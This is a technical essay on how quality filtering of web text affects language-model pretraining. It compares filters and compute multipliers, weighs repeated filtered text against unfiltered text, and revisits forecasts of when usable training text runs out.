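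The main results are a compute multiplier of 2.1 over DCLM's classifier (1.8 on one pool and 2.5 on the other) and 4.7 over unfiltered data. Both "unfiltered" pools had already been processed. One had passed through RefinedWeb's rules and partial deduplication. The other, Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, had been deduplicated globally, and 30 percent of its tokens were synthetic text, mostly web pages rephrased by a language model. The 4.7 is therefore the gain from applying a classifier to text that is already fairly clean, and the gain from the whole process of turning a raw crawl into a training set is presumably larger.

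The average also hides large differences between tests. On the RefinedWeb pool, BETR's multiplier over unfiltered data was 17.9 on ARC-Easy but 1.9 on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. DCLM's classifier had a multiplier of 10.2 on ARC-Easy but 1.0 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, so it saved no compute there. The researchers suggest that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents.

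Selecting text to resemble certain benchmarks could raise scores on them through leaked test questions, or by making the model good at those benchmarks and little else. The researchers used only the benchmarks' training questions where these existed, and removing text that overlapped with the test questions hardly changed the scores, which rules out simple leakage. To address the second concern, they repeated the procedure with 39 other benchmarks as the target. The table shows the results on the RefinedWeb pool. The scores are for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the multipliers come from the fitted curves.

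| Selection method | Multiplier on the ten main benchmarks | Score on those ten | Score on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM's classifier | 2.6 | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 others | 3.1 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 4.7 | 66.5 | 44.2 |

The method with the largest multiplier brought no improvement on the 39 other benchmarks. On Nemotron-CC it raised the score from 45.0 to 48.5, but DCLM's classifier reached 50.4. Targeting the 39 benchmarks produced a model that still performed well on the ten it had not targeted, although its 0.2-point lead over DCLM's classifier is within the noise. Performance on those ten plateaued over the first five target benchmarks, then improved as the researchers added more. A diverse set of target benchmarks seems to protect against narrow gains, and a multiplier measured on the target benchmarks is a poor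 guide to general ability.

DCLM's classifier and the two versions of BETR had only 19 percent of their top-ranked documents in common. DCLM's classifier and BETR targeted at the 39 benchmarks shared 32 percent, yet their selections led to nearly equal scores. This low overlap suggests that there is no single best tenth of the web.

### Weaker filters for larger runs

All of these comparisons kept the top 10 percent. The researchers also tried 3, 30 and 100 percent on Nemotron-CC with BETR aimed at the ten main benchmarks. The best share was 3 percent at 10²⁰ operations, 10 percent around 10²² and 30 percent at 10²³. They fitted the trend with

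best share in percent = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

where C is the training compute in operations. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the best share by about 1.8. A strict filter thus loses to a looser one as compute grows, like the converging curves in the invented example. The models in this comparison were trained on fresh text, without repeats, so scarcity does not explain the result. The researchers think small models need cleaner text, while large ones can learn from noisier and more varied text. Mohri and colleagues later took this much further, to conditions where no filter at all was best.

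The size of the effect is uncertain. The fitted models stop at 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the result at 10²³ is an extrapolation by a factor of 17. On the RefinedWeb pool, the exponent was 0.14 instead of 0.25, and the predicted best share at 10²³ was 10 percent. The trend also depends on model size and training tokens growing together in the most efficient proportion. When the researchers held the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only added tokens, the best share rose much more slowly and stayed under 30 percent at all budgets below 10²⁴ operations. The case for weakening the filter is therefore less strong for developers who train small models on far more tokens than is efficient for training, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run.

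### Better data against better models

Filtering is one of several reasons why a given score now takes less compute to reach. An experiment published in September 2026 divided the improvement between data and model design. It used seven public model recipes, from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2 (2025), and seven public corpora, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. A recipe covers the architecture, optimizer and training settings. The experimenters trained combinations of recipes and corpora with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

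At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest to the newest corpus gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and switching from the oldest to the newest recipe gave 3.7. The researchers summarize this as 3.24 times more gain from data. Multipliers compound, so counting doublings is a fairer comparison. The newest corpus gave about 3.6 doublings and the newest recipe about 1.9, so data accounts for roughly two thirds of the combined gain.

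Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but when the experimenters compared the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair, they found a gain of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. This discrepancy looks inconsistent with their finding that, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations, one fixed effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, which suggests that the two kinds of improvement interact little.

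These results are compatible, because gains in points can add up exactly even when the joint compute multiplier is not the product of the separate ones. Suppose the old combination scores 30 at 10¹⁷ operations, 40 at 10¹⁸ and 45 at 10¹⁹, and that new data and a new recipe each add 5 points at every budget. Either one alone reaches 45 at 10¹⁸ operations instead of 10¹⁹, a multiplier of 10. Together they add 10 points, so they reach 45 at the budget where the old combination scores 35, which is about 3 × 10¹⁷. The joint multiplier is therefore about 32 instead of 100. It would equal the product only if the curves were straight and parallel when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The additive result also comes from a single budget with one run per combination, and interactions may account for some of the other 12 percent.

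Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a similar shortfall among changes to model design. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because the other parts don't fit the engine. Swapping old parts into a modern model one at a time can therefore exaggerate the gain from each new part.

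The 12.0 figure does not isolate the effect of quality filtering. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages linked in Reddit posts with enough upvotes, so people had already selected its text to some extent. Later corpora draw on crawls of the whole web, use better text extraction, and filter with trained classifiers, and the experiment measured all these changes together. Its benchmarks also favor some corpora over others. The Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because patents, court opinions and program code help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The experimenters expect that quite different data would have done better on coding tests.

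The models were also tiny, and the largest compute budget was about 1/570 of that of DCLM's standard run with 7 billion parameters. If larger models need less filtering, as the BETR results suggest, the gain from data may shrink with scale, though broader crawls could become more valuable. The experiment probably also understates the value of model research, because much of that work keeps large training runs from failing, which doesn't help a small run that would have succeeded anyway. The experimenters raise most of these points themselves. I trust the direction of the result at this scale much more than the ratio.

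### How much of past progress came from data

Other estimates of progress come from released models. One widely used estimate, restated in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Over that period, the pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means compute efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year.

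Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, who led that study, reviewed the evidence again in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess for all training, including the stages after pretraining, is now about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He has little confidence in the exact number because developers often do not disclose their compute, benchmarks saturate too quickly to track long trends, and his earlier model assumed that all developers had equally good software at any one time.

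A gain of 10 times a year compounds to a factor of a million over six years. Ho found that hard to reconcile with the modest differences in design between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. He proposed two explanations, better data and improvements whose value grows with scale, and thought both were important.

The case for data comes largely from Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge points out that the Chinese model Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to a larger dataset that is much closer to the tasks models are tested on. He admits he offers no detailed evidence, and he proposed testing the claim by training each recipe, old and new, on both old and new data. The 2026 experiment did essentially that, and its small-scale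 result supported his claim.

But Ho's "data" covers much more than filtered web text. It includes synthetic mathematics and code, examples written by paid experts, and practice environments for later training. Some of these gains also depend on compute that the usual accounting leaves out. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, its teacher. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. None of these gains can be credited to removing bad web pages. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a more relevant estimate. It guesses that better data accounts for a factor of 8 in a 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, based on a newer model trained on FineWeb-Edu.

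Gundlach and colleagues provide the main evidence for the other explanation. They compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's multiplier was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower, better one. If developers adopt such a design once and then train larger models, the measured multiplier over the LSTM keeps growing without any new invention. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they account for a gain of 3,360 times since 2012, mostly from the Transformer. The historical estimate is 22,000 times, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

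Alex Fogelson, one of the co-authors, wrote in a forum reply that the team does not claim that data must fill the gap, and certainly not that data explain improvements in capability more broadly. The team ran no experiments comparing datasets. Their figure for data, at most a factor of 3, comes from the DCLM comparisons, and they considered it too uncertain to include in the total. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because changing the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25 percent moves the total from 485 to 35,860, and at the upper end the gap disappears.

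Their study also measured loss, whereas the 2026 experiment measured benchmark scores. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests that better data may improve task performance much more than it improves loss. FineWeb-Edu's filter, which improved MMLU scores but not the prediction of general web text, would have a multiplier below 1 if measured by loss on such text.

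## Scarce-data experiments and forecasts of running out of text

A strict filter can leave less text than a large training run needs. The finished DCLM dataset, called DCLM-Baseline, contains 3.8 trillion tokens, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion. Getting that many tokens from DCLM-Baseline alone would take more than eight epochs. In general,

epochs = training tokens / (pool size × share kept),

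so halving the share kept doubles the number of epochs. A developer who is short of text has to choose between repeating good text many times and using worse text fewer times.

### What a repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models for R epochs on U unique tokens. They then worked out how much fresh text, U_eq, would have given the same loss in a single epoch. The average value of a repeated token is

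η = (U_eq − U) / (RU − U).

If four epochs over 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one epoch over 3.4 billion, the 3 billion repeated tokens are equivalent to 2.4 billion fresh ones, so η is 2.4/3 = 0.8.

For models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. After that, the value fell more slowly when there were more training tokens per parameter. About 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of compute, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal after a DeepMind model. At or below that ratio, the value fell to one half after four to five epochs, compared with about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. In about a quarter of the cases that Chai and Xiong could check, the repeated run ended with a higher loss than a single epoch over the same text. The best number of epochs on a fixed dataset also fell with model size,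 from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

These figures apply when the whole dataset repeats. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* that a scarce source can repeat more often if the rest of the training text is fresh, with the best number of repeats reaching 15 to 20. They also mixed the top-scoring documents from a small sample of DCLM's web text with the unselected text and varied how strict the selection was. The top 5 percent worked best up to about 5 billion training tokens, and the top 10 percent worked best after that. By 30 billion tokens, the top 10 percent gave a loss of 2.33, while the top 1 percent, which contained only 26 million tokens, gave 2.80. The loss was measured on the quality classifier's own training data, so a looser filter was better than more repetition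 even on the kind of text the filter was built to select.

### Ten epochs of the best tenth

Fang and colleagues tested the trade-off with larger models. They compared DCLM-Baseline with the text it was selected from, DCLM's reproduction of RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger. Both datasets were used for the same total number of training tokens, so the model made ten passes over the small dataset or one over the large one.

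Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives CORE scores for DCLM-Baseline at three settings of weight decay, which makes memorization harder by shrinking every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step.

| Epochs | Unique tokens | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
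| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With the default weight decay, training for ten epochs scored 6.1 points lower than training on fresh text, and doubling the weight decay narrowed the gap to 2.7 points. With the doubled weight decay, ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline beat one epoch of RefinedWeb, and the same held at several smaller compute budgets. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of epochs.

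If data became much scarcer than compute, they expect that heavily repeating DCLM-Baseline, the more strictly filtered dataset, would do worse than repeating RefinedWeb a couple of times. They had already seen a milder version of this when repeated DCLM-Baseline, with too few unique tokens for the size of the model, fell behind a single pass over RefinedWeb.

Some developers repeat strictly filtered text. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained for four epochs on 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. But the benefit of repetition depends on the quality of the text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a German-language study, trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens and then tuned them to follow instructions. A model trained on random text answered 9.1 percent of questions correctly. Training on one strictly filtered subset, repeated 3.2 times,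 raised this to 14.2 percent, while a weaker subset repeated 4.8 times raised it to 9.6 percent.

### Training on the whole pool

Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset gives the best model when compute is unlimited. For each version of the data, they varied the number of parameters and training tokens over several orders of magnitude and took the lowest loss they could reach. Training on all of Common Crawl was infeasible, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's 240-trillion-token pool and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared five filters on the smallest sample.

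| Version of the sample | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 670 million |
| Stop-word rule | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition rules | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English filter | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

Unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. For the model with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking the four looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens. From 330 million parameters upward, it overtook all five filters after enough epochs, and did so sooner for larger models. The best loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. The loss is an average over C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts, all much cleaner than a raw crawl, so this measure should, if anything, have favored filtering.

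DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage here because its sample had only 14 million tokens, so training on 11 billion tokens meant nearly 800 epochs, compared with 16 for the unfiltered sample. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. Large models still did better when trained for long enough on the unfiltered sample. Scores on three easy benchmarks were noisy but followed roughly the same pattern.

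The researchers then deliberately added junk, either random strings made from 10,000 invented "words" of three to eight letters or extra web documents with their words shuffled. Either kind made the smallest model worse. The gap narrowed as models grew, and at 330 million parameters the shuffled documents became an advantage after about 11 billion training tokens. This held for every amount of shuffled text tested except the largest, which was eight times the size of the original sample, and the loss in that run was still falling when it ended. A model can still learn from shuffled text that words such as "France" and "Paris" are connected, because they occur together. The advantage did not extend to the first token of a document, where the model cannot yet tell whether the text is shuffled.

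Mohri and colleagues explain the role of size by capacity. A large network can process junk with parameters that do not interfere with those it uses for good text, while a small one has to share them. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model whose inputs come from several tasks that it can tell apart perfectly. The model's rank, r, limits how many independent patterns it can represent. The lowest error it can reach is

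σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise,

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns in descending order, and a pattern counts as stronger if it is more common. Suppose junk forms one pattern with strength 3 and good text another with strength 2. A model of rank 1 learns the junk and has an error of 4 from the good text, while a model of rank 2 learns both. The proof assumes unlimited data, so it explains why junk need not harm a large model, but not why shuffled documents help one that is short of text.

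False statements should do more damage than gibberish, because a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the error. To see how common such text is, Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for documents matching keywords from four MMLU subjects and had a language model judge them. Supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one in every subject, though most documents did neither. This small check covered only a few academic topics, so it provides little evidence about health advice or politics.

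### How far the result extends

The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grows quickly with the size of the pool. To beat the best result from RefinedWeb, a 1-billion-parameter model needed about one epoch of the 670-million-token sample, about three of a 2-billion-token sample and about ten of the 10-billion-token sample. An 80-million-parameter model never beat that result on the largest sample.

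Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to the full pool, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter, as in DeepSeek V4, or four epochs. Both assumptions gave a crossover near 10³⁰ operations. The first implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained for some 42 epochs, and the second a model of about 170 trillion parameters. The largest training runs they cite used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the crossover is 2,000 times larger. Runs would reach it in 4.7 years at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models, but in a forecast cited by Mohri and colleagues, they reach only 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

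This projection is fragile because the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample, and because it compares unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb, a looser filter than many developers use. Small random samples also contain few duplicates, while the whole crawl contains many, and nobody has tested whether the result holds with that much duplication. The pool predates 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text. DeepSeek filtered its more recent web data to remove auto-generated and templated pages, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

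All the models were dense, meaning that every parameter processes every token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. Mohri and colleagues thought that such models might need more careful data selection, but Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found a reason to expect the opposite when text is scarce. Eight epochs did little harm to their dense model with 80 million parameters, while four epochs harmed mixtures with equally many active parameters, and at 32 epochs the mixtures performed worse than the dense model. Strong regularization reduced the damage but didn't remove it. If large mixtures behave the same way, repeating a small, strictly filtered dataset will harm them after fewer epochs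 than it would harm dense models.

### Why the two results are compatible

Fang and colleagues fixed the number of training tokens, and their model saw each RefinedWeb token once, so the experiment missed most of the benefit a larger dataset offers over many epochs. Mohri and colleagues fixed the data pool and trained until more training stopped helping, by which point models had little left to learn from the small filtered datasets. Their result is consistent with the reversal that Fang and colleagues expected under severe scarcity, and with the BETR finding that looser filters work better for larger training runs.

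The looser dataset in the first experiment had also already passed RefinedWeb's rules, while Mohri and colleagues used the raw crawl. The first experiment measured benchmark scores, and the second mainly measured loss. Nait Saada and colleagues showed that these can move in opposite directions when a quality classifier filters the data, so some of the apparent conflict may come from the difference in measures.

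Most developers are somewhere between these extremes. In a small test with a fixed number of training tokens, Jha and colleagues found that one epoch of DCLM's unfiltered pool beat 32 epochs of DCLM-Baseline. They think a filter of medium strictness would probably beat both, which fits the result of Sedova and colleagues. Developers can also vary filtering and repetition by document. Olmo 3's developers repeated the best pages and sampled the rest at lower rates.

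### Forecasts of the data wall

The choice of filter also affects forecasts of the data wall, the point at which training runs would need more usable human-written text than exists. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, published by Epoch AI in November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues projected that high-quality text would run out around 2024 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers.

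After filtered web text beat curated collections in the RefinedWeb results, Epoch AI raised its estimate of high-quality text fivefold, because the web is far larger than any curated collection. Evidence that models can train for several epochs raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Its 2024 estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Epoch AI expected training runs to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 (an 80 percent interval).

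Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), built the estimate from three quantities:

- **Text on the indexed web.** Google's index contains roughly 250 billion pages with about 7,000 bytes of text each, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these gives 440 trillion tokens, and a simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion.
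- **The usable share.** They put this at 10 to 40 percent.
- **Repetition.** They allow a factor of 3 to 5 for training on the same text more than once.

The low ends of the ranges for usable share and repetition give 153 trillion tokens, and the high ends give 1,020 trillion. A usable share of 20 percent with fourfold repetition gives 408 trillion, close to the 400 trillion in the main projection.

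The later measurements by Chai and Xiong support the repetition factor. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted formula gives repeated tokens half the value of fresh ones at about 5.5 epochs. Counting the first epoch in full and the other 4.5 at half value, the repeated text is equivalent to about 3.3 times as much fresh text. At 300 tokens per parameter, the same calculation gives 5.8 times as much.

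The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had historically grown by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, they would reach the full stock of 408 trillion tokens in 4.2 years, which gives the forecast's median date of 2028. If developers use 20 tokens per parameter, training on D tokens takes 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D² operations, or about 5 × 10²⁸ for the full stock.

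The next table varies only the usable share, with fourfold repetition throughout. It is illustrative arithmetic and not a forecast.

| Usable share | Effective stock | Years after 2024 until full use | Operations to use it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 41 trillion | 1.6 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 20% | 408 trillion | 4.2 | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 100% | 2,040 trillion | 6.1 | 1.2 × 10³⁰ |

A tenfold change in the usable share moves the projected date of running out of text by about 2.6 years, or by only 1.8 years if training sets grow 3.7-fold a year, a later figure from Epoch AI. Uncertainty about the size of the web matters at least as much. The 95 percent interval for that size runs from 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens, a range that moves the date by 3.2 years at the slower growth rate.

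In the bottom row, an unfiltered token counts as much as a filtered one. Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text becomes the better choice only near 10³⁰ operations, which is roughly the compute this row requires. The two numbers agree partly by luck, since they come from pools of different sizes. Still, a developer who runs short of filtered text at 10²⁸ operations would probably gain more from loosening the filter than from removing it.

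The top row is too pessimistic, because published retention rates have different denominators. DCLM-Baseline, which includes only English, keeps about 2 percent of a raw pool that contains many copies of the same pages, but 10 percent of the text that passed RefinedWeb's rules. Villalobos and colleagues apply their 10 to 40 percent to *deduplicated* text. In Olmo 3's pipeline, deduplication removed three quarters of the documents that had passed the filtering rules. If the same held for the raw pool, 2 percent of it would be about 8 percent of the unique text, and the effective stock would be about 160 trillion tokens instead of 41. The evidence behind the 10 to 40 percent range also mixes denominators. One of the experiments kept the best half of a deduplicated crawl, which was a tenth of the raw text.

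The published sizes of training sets have recently grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Epoch AI lists 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Qwen3 a year later, a 2.4-fold increase, but DeepSeek V4, released in 2026, used 32 to 33 trillion. These are open models, and the leading American companies rarely disclose such figures. The counts can also include repeated and synthetic text, so they don't measure how much of the stock of human-written text is in use.

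Developers can also shift the date when text runs out by changing the size of the model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training smaller models on 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20 would exhaust the stock of text a year earlier. Once the text runs out, developers can add parameters while keeping the dataset the same size. Epoch AI calculates that this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before progress levels off.

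*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still cites the 2024 estimate for the date of the data wall. But text can become a constraint well before it runs out. Forethought, a research organization, judges in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that limits on data quantity and quality already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. It adds that AI progress kept its overall pace in 2025 because of new techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.
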